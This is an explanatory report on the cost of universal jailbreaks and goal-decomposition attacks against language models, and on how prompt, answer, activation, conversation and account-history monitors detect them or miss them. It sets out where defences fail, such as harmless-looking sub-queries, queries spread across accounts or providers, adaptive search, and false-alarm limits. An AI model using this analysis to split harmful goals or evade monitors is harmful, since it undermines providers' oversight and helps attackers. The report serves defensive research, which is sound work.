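Customers of a closed model pay by the token, so a price in dollars is more useful to them than a count of operations. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They collected 67 static techniques, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums. These were 23 ways to present a request, 21 additions, 17 ways to transform the text and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

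Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tested it on 24 new ones and, if it passed again, on the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

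| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Found in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search, from half as many combinations. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more reliably.

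The averages of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They are a little misleading for an attacker who needs only one, especially when many of the successes are variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries one random combination at a time, screens it on eight requests, and pays for about a hundred tests only if it looks promising. In the domains where random search had found a universal jailbreak, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the screening would multiply the cost by roughly five to eleven.

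Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for that model in biology, even with expert guidance.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude labour. Davies instead measures effort in hours of expert work, and reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If an expert charged $100 an hour, the seven-hour jailbreak Davies described would cost $700 in labour, probably far more than the tokens.

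### What "none found" leaves open

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit. After 1,000 random draws with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because that rate would produce 1,000 straight failures about 5% of the time. In a set of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit means only that someone drawing at random from this toolkit would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find one.

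The judge may have missed some too. In a validation sample, it failed to recognise about 24% of the replies that people had identified as successful. If it missed the same share everywhere, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the threshold.

The test's most important omission is dynamic attacks. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress, so omitting them probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most. The test also covered chat replies rather than agents, and every combination carried the whole harmful request. It therefore gives no evidence about static decomposition or adaptive search.

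FAR.AI argues that attackers will try another model if one refuses, so the model with the weakest safeguards matters most. This is a good argument if that model is capable enough for the attacker's goal. If only Fable 5 could do the work, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for $58 would not be enough.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results in November, by which time several of the companies had released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, covers some of these. It measures the chance that a single attempt, using one message or several, gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 against Astra, or 12 against Neon, for an even chance of success. Gray Swan's measure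 isn't comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack that uses few resources can still produce useless answers. In one PAIR run that Ehghaghi and colleagues describe, the attacking model kept softening a request about illegal downloads until the request became how to share open-source software. The target model gave ordinary advice, and the judge counted this as a success because it was given the rewritten prompt instead of the original goal.

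Researchers can't easily check whether a dangerous answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline such questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For a Claude model, they reworded the maths problems to sound dangerous so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions.

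They define the jailbreak tax as

$$T = \frac{B - A}{B}$$

where $B$ is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and $A$ is its accuracy under the jailbreak, leaving out the questions it still refused. One Llama model normally got 93.9% of the maths problems right. PAIR's tax on it was as high as 91%, which means that only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct.

Other attacks, including retraining the model and showing it many examples of compliance, caused almost no loss of accuracy. The model could therefore still solve the problems, and PAIR's losses came from the attack. Nikolić and colleagues also found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how accurate the answers were.

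An attacker cares about both the success rate and the jailbreak tax. If an attack gets a reply to a share $S$ of questions, the share answered correctly is $S \times B \times (1-T)$, where $B$ is the model's normal accuracy and $T$ is the tax. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. An attack with an 80% success rate and a 90% tax gets correct answers to 7.2% of questions, while one with a 30% success rate and no tax gets correct answers to 27%.

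Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic on harmless science questions. For each set of questions, the researchers chose the best of ten ways of asking, with and without a jailbreak. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost.

| Subject of the questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
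|---|---|---|
| Difficult general science | 39.5% | 5.5% |
| Biology knowledge | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Virology | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Laboratory protocols | 30.2% | 0% |
| DNA cloning | 31.1% | 24.5% |
| Average | 33.1% | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's accuracy loss came from the cloning questions, and its average loss on the other four subjects was only 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher in all five subjects than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, an automated search that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

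Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a code or cipher. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question, while the stronger models could decode and answer it. This probably explains much of the improvement.

Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement in larger Llama models, but both results could be right. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which usually leave the question recoverable, whereas PAIR's attacking model can change the question itself, even when told not to. A better target model can't recover a detail the prompt no longer contains. The choice of attack may therefore affect answer quality as much as the strength of the target model does.

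The low figure for Opus 4.6 also has important limits. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak got past the safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. A preliminary test used longer biology tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training used tools and delegated work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average. Some of that loss occurred because the attacks were awkward to adapt to agents, so a determined attacker might do better.

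### What an attacker loses by splitting the goal

Both studies of the jailbreak tax cover attacks that put the whole question in a single prompt. A sub-query needs no disguise, so the target model can answer it as accurately as any other ordinary question. The attacker can still lose accuracy if the plan omits something necessary, an answer is wrong, or the weak model combines correct answers badly.

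Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of including everything it needs, each of its six answers has a 97% chance of being right, and the weak model has an 80% chance of combining correct answers properly. If these chances are independent, the final result is right about 60% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.97^6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.60$). If the target model would have been right 90% of the time when asked directly, the attacker has lost a third of that accuracy. Haiku 4.5 lost about as much under the average jailbreak, although here nothing impaired the target model.

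In experiments, splitting lowered accuracy on the questions that Brown and colleagues' target model would have answered anyway, but it helped the small Qwen agent in DecompBench complete more tasks. Splitting probably hurts most on questions that a strong model answers best when it sees them whole, and may help on long tasks that an agent would otherwise mismanage.

Improving the target model should make its individual answers more accurate, but it won't correct a bad plan or a bad combination of answers. The planning and combining depend on the attacker's own model, although a better attacker model may also need less help from the target.

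### What splitting costs

The $2NL$ formula roughly estimates the computation needed to split a goal. Suppose the attacker's model and the target each have 8 billion parameters. Suppose also that planning takes 500 tokens, each of six sub-queries takes 300 including its answer, and combining the answers takes 2,000. The attack then processes 4,300 tokens, which takes about 69 trillion operations. That is much closer to PAIR's figure for Tulu3-8B-DPO than to GCG's, although the comparison is loose because PAIR's figure averages over many goals and includes a judge.

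An adaptive attacker also has to reread the earlier answers before choosing each new question. With six questions, this adds 4,500 tokens and roughly doubles the computation. With 30 questions, it adds about 130,000 tokens and over 2,000 trillion operations, four times GCG's figure. Software can store much of this work between questions, so the real difference is likely to be smaller, but a long adaptive search can still take a lot of computation even if it uses few queries.

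An attacker pays once to find a universal jailbreak and can then reuse it across a domain, whereas a decomposition usually needs a new plan for each goal. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $278 to find and one cent per use, while decomposition costs ten cents per goal. The jailbreak would become cheaper only after about 3,100 goals, or after more than 150,000 if it cost $14,000 to find. Someone with a few specific goals may therefore have little reason to look for a universal jailbreak, unless decomposition produces much worse answers or is more likely to get the account suspended.

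These prices are invented, and real ones would have to include failed attempts and the work of checking answers. Brown and colleagues made a partly fair comparison by giving PAIR and decomposition the same limit on calls to the target and scoring both by correct answers. But they didn't measure computation or money, and a call with a long disguised prompt can cost much more than one with a short question.

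The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a broader rating, which Ferreira says follows the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. Accurate answers could raise an attack's rating for capability gains, and low cost could raise its rating for ease of deployment. To apply the rating to decomposition, someone would still have to decide what to rate, because a list of sub-queries for one goal is narrow in scope, while a program that writes such lists for any goal could be very broad.

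## Which defences detect which family

A defence can detect an attack only if its input contains some sign of the attack. One prompt may be enough to reveal prompt optimisation, but a defence may need to read most of the sub-queries to detect static decomposition or adaptive search. Reading more takes more computation, reduces users' privacy and causes the defence to wrongly flag more honest users.

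### One prompt at a time

The simplest guardrail is a classifier that scores each incoming prompt for suspicion and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers often grade a classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a filter for the city assistant gives two attackers' messages scores of 9 and 4, and three tourists' messages 7, 3 and 2. The attacker's message scores higher in five of the six possible attacker-tourist pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

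Brown and colleagues used this measure to compare jailbreak prompts with sub-queries. They ran the same attacks on the BSD questions, which leading models tend to refuse, and on an older set of questions that the models answer. The classifier then predicted which set each prompt came from. The test is demanding because the BSD questions are more dangerous versions of questions in the older set, so both sets cover the same topics.

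| Classifier | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on sub-queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

As released, the classifier did little better than chance on sub-queries. Training helped, but the examples came from the same attacks and the same attacking model as the test, an overlap real defenders can't count on. Even then, when a harmful sub-query was paired with a harmless one, the classifier scored the harmless one as more harmful about a quarter of the time. A provider could catch more harmful sub-queries by lowering the threshold, but would also block many students and researchers asking ordinary biology questions.

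The results for jailbreak prompts are more encouraging, but they cover only known attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that a filter that stops those attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

### The answer and the model's internal signals

A filter on the target model's answers can catch a jailbreak that the prompt filter missed, because the harmful content has to appear in the reply. It is little help against static decomposition or adaptive search, where the attacker can assemble the harmful answer from harmless replies.

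Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* originally checked prompts and answers separately. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework. Anthropic says these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

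An answer can be hard to judge without the question. For example, "The third one on your list" identifies a city only to someone who has the list. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads each answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

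Anthropic then found a much cheaper signal inside the model. For every token, a language model calculates a long list of activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

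The probe was nearly as accurate as a separate classifier in Anthropic's tests, and the two worked better together because they made different mistakes. The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends the most suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to the separate classifier. It uses 3.5% of the computation the original pair of classifiers needed. When Anthropic ran it in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

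In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in this system. None of their jailbreaks got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the original system's rate, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so some of the improvement could be luck. An intermediate version had also withstood the paid testers' attempts, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

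Internal signals are unlikely to help much with sub-queries, because a probe can detect a harmful purpose only if the model's activations reflect one. Brown and colleagues found that, in the activations of a small Llama model, jailbreak prompts resembled questions that models refuse, while sub-queries mostly resembled questions that models answer.

### A whole conversation

If the attacker asks all the sub-queries in one conversation, a monitor can consider them together. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their sequential monitor is a language model that estimates, after each message, the probability that the user's messages so far serve a malicious purpose. In the city example, a question about trams would score low on its own, but the score should rise if the same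 user has already asked about the coast, the population and the latitude.

Chen, Joshi and colleagues reported that even cheap models did this well. However, they counted a flag as correct if it came at any point up to the sub-query that made the goal achievable. They would therefore have counted a monitor as correct even if it flagged a harmful conversation at the first message, before the user had asked for anything unusual.

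In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at Oxford published a benchmark that also tests the timing. It has about 6,200 transcripts of agents using tools. Of these, 1,747 are for decomposition, including 583 harmless ones, and 2,828 are for prompt injection. The other 1,644 copy the start of a harmful decomposition transcript but end with the agent refusing to continue.

A flag counts as well timed only if it falls within the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the step that achieves the whole goal. Suppose an office agent must never help with surprise parties. It looks up a birthday at message 4, agrees at message 12 to tell the guests to keep the party secret, and sends the final invitations at message 20. A flag from message 12 to 20 would count. A flag at message 4 would be too early, because people look up birthdays for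 many reasons, and one at message 22 would be too late to stop the party.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows results on decomposition for five of them, all using Gemma 4 26B. For the last two columns, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | Flagged within the harm window |
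|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| Uses a prompt from Chen, Joshi and colleagues, with reasoning | 0.96 | 95% | 26% |

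The monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, but even the best one flagged only half of the harmful ones at the right time. That figure is a little high because the threshold was chosen on the test transcripts. With a threshold set on separate transcripts, the best result fell to 38%.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The monitor that judged the requests together often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Counting only its scores for the agent's messages would have raised its result from 17% to 41%. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation for the harmful act, such as drafting a deceptive message without sending it, two were on steps that were arguably harmful already, and one had no justification.

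Whether an early flag is a mistake therefore depends on how the provider responds. An early flag is useful if the provider only watches the conversation more closely, especially when the attacker is collecting facts and keeps whatever earlier answers revealed. But if the provider ends the conversation, it will also cut off people who took the same first steps for good reasons.

The monitors that judge an agent's actions also had trouble with refusals. In most cases, they flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want to know about the request, but it would need to allow for the extra flags.

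These AUCs are much higher than the 0.60 that Brown and colleagues measured for sub-queries, but the two tests aren't comparable. The harmless transcripts in the Oxford test were ordinary multi-step tasks, which are easier to tell apart from an attack than harmless questions on the same dangerous topic. In about 60% of the harmful transcripts with a harm window, the agent also did something harmful before it reached the final goal, unlike a chatbot that answers ten innocent questions about a city. This helps to explain how a monitor that read one message at a time could reach 0.90.

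The benchmark also fixes every sub-query in advance, so it tests static decomposition rather than adaptive search. An adaptive attacker chooses each question based on earlier answers, which might make the questions' common purpose easier to recognise or might make them look like ordinary curiosity. Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would detect someone trying to evade it.

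Rereading the conversation also takes computation. Over 30 messages, a monitor that starts from the beginning after each new message reads $1+2+\dots+30 = 465$ messages, compared with 30 if it reads each message once. Smaller models reduce the computation needed. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 on the main decomposition transcripts when it judged the requests together.

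### An account's history

A conversation monitor can't detect the attack if each sub-query arrives in a new conversation, as in DecompBench. The provider then has to link the conversations through the user's account. Brown and colleagues mention people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do, so the fraud was apparent only from the pattern of requests.

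The obvious method is to check as many of each user's most recent queries as the classifier can read at once. In Brown and colleagues' tests, this worked when about half of a user's queries were harmful but failed when harmful queries were rare, because most of the recent ones were then about something else.

One defence keeps a buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries from a user's whole history. Whenever the user sends a new query, a classifier checks whether the queries in the buffer together amount to misuse. If they do, the system refuses all of that user's later requests.

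| Classifier | AUC, single prompts | AUC, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The buffer hardly helped the small classifier, even though the classifier had special training. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding a pattern in a list of them. Storing a user's queries apparently helps little unless the model can work out what they have in common.

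The result may not apply to an attacker with only one goal. Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries. A simulated attacker with 400 queries, half of them harmful, would give the buffer far more evidence than someone who needs six sub-queries for a single question. False alarms also rose sharply for every classifier as the harmful share of an attacker's queries fell.

The buffer can leave most users' answers unchanged, unlike a limit on what every answer may leak. It also adds only one classifier call per query.

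The table shows which families of attack each kind of defence can detect. The entries for adaptive search are mostly inferences from how the attack works, because neither benchmark tested it separately.

| What the defence reads | Prompt optimisation | Static decomposition | Adaptive search | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Often, if it recognises the disguise | Rarely | Rarely | Blocked questions on sensitive subjects |
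| The answer | Often, since the answer is harmful | Rarely | Rarely | Answers cut off partway |
| Internal signals | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Few blocks in Anthropic's tests |
| Whole conversation | Yes, including gradual escalation | Often, if all the sub-queries are in it | Probably, under the same condition | Interrupted work, and someone else's software reading it |
| Account history | Yes, including repeated failures | Sometimes, if one account sends everything | Sometimes, and refused questions add evidence | Stored records and wrongful suspensions |

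### Ten harmful conversations in a million

A monitor with a high AUC can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms, because nearly all chatbot conversations are harmless. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one in 1,000 flagged conversations is harmful.

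In general, if a share $h$ of conversations is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)}$$

When $h$ is very small, the result depends almost entirely on $f$. At the 10% limit in the Oxford tests, the provider would have 100,000 false alarms, and one flag in 10,000 would be correct. At 0.05%, the share of queries that Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged, it would have 500 false alarms, and one flag in 51 would be correct.

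If a person took five minutes to review each flag, the 10,000 false alarms would take 833 hours. A provider might instead suspend accounts automatically, but then it would suspend a thousand honest users for every attacker. Heavy users would be the most likely to be wrongly suspended, because someone with 200 harmless conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one ($1-0.99^{200}$).

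A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent of the first check's, only 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain. The reduction would be smaller in practice because real checks share some errors. Anthropic combines a probe with a separate classifier to get this benefit.

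Some monitors can't reach a false alarm rate of 1%. Pramod and colleagues' monitors score each message from 1 to 10. If 3% of harmless transcripts contain a message that gets the top score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false alarm rate of at least 3%. They tried a limit of 2% on their three main monitors with Gemma 4, for decomposition and for prompt injection, and no threshold met it in five of the six cases.

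### Layers in deployed products

No single defence in the table covers all three families, so providers use several at once. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI recommend independent layers, each of which might catch what another misses. They advise developers to:

- monitor the model's written reasoning, where an intention to comply may show before the answer does
- monitor its activations
- filter prompts and answers, taking the earlier conversation into account
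- train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's
- test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones

They point out that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted every attack in their tests, come from companies that had worked on layered safeguards for more than a year. That fits their advice, though it doesn't show which layers stopped the attacks. Most of the advice is best suited to defending against prompt optimisation. Taking the conversation into account could expose a goal split into parts, but none of the five recommendations includes linking separate conversations.

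Monitoring the model's reasoning may also become less useful. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged Astra is harder to monitor this way than earlier models.

OpenAI's safeguards include more than those on FAR.AI's list. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rates all three versions as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and says it adapted the safeguards to each version. According to NeuralTrust, a fast classifier picks out conversations on those two subjects, and a slower model then decides whether an answer breaks the rules. For the two larger versions, Sol and Terra, another classifier reads the model's activations and can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to continue. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted defenders.

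Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable 5's safety depends heavily on its classifiers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small number of trusted partners. Wrongful blocks on Fable 5 do less harm to specialists if they can get access to Mythos 5. The underlying model doesn't necessarily become harder to misuse with each release, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 assisted with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

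Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those that Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block. Monitoring suits sub-queries well, because a provider can answer a question that is acceptable on its own and still count it towards a pattern.

### Where the record runs out

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's queries to one stable account. If the queries come from several accounts, each account's history contains only part of the pattern. If they go to several providers, no provider has the whole pattern, however good its monitor is. Queries to open models that people run on their own computers leave no record with any provider.

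The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. A business that builds a model into its app may send thousands of users' questions to the provider, and a monitor that treated them as one person's could find a pattern that nobody intended. Separate identifiers for each user would solve this, but some businesses don't want the provider to keep their users' questions. OpenAI lets approved businesses keep nearly all of their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Those businesses then become responsible for making sure their users follow the rules.

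### Whether tracking users is worth the cost

The argument for tracking is that it may be the only way to detect a well-split goal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. It also says that OpenAI's existing safeguards evaluate each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers the company doesn't keep. Those safeguards could therefore miss a goal split among separate conversations. Without tracking, the main alternative is to refuse more questions from everyone.

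Opponents reply that the records are dangerous. Prompts from a law firm or hospital may contain secrets about clients or patients, and a provider that stores them could lose them in a breach or have to hand them over to a court. Pramod and colleagues, who build monitors, call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and regard its false alarms as an ethical question.

In 2026, Anthropic required businesses using Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. In August, OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without OpenAI keeping the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer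 Data* describes the announcement as a dig at Anthropic. Anthropic then softened its rule, planning to let businesses keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. In the meantime, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 without Anthropic retaining their data.

OpenAI's approach could prevent much of the loss of privacy if it works, but the company has released few technical details. False alarms would still occur, and they might be harder to correct, because staff who can't read a conversation can't easily tell whether the signal was wrong.

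Wrongful blocks are already a problem. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added when it brought back Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users whose requests are flagged fall back to an older model, which is much less harmful than losing an account. Anthropic had also planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, which would have left users unable to challenge the restriction. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong backlash.

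The case for tracking is therefore strongest when the possible harm is severe, the records are short-lived, and a flag leads to closer checks rather than an immediate ban. Providers could also keep histories only for a few dangerous subjects, which would spare most users from tracking. But these histories would reveal a split goal only if enough of its sub-queries were recognisably about one of those subjects, and they would never include the question about trams.
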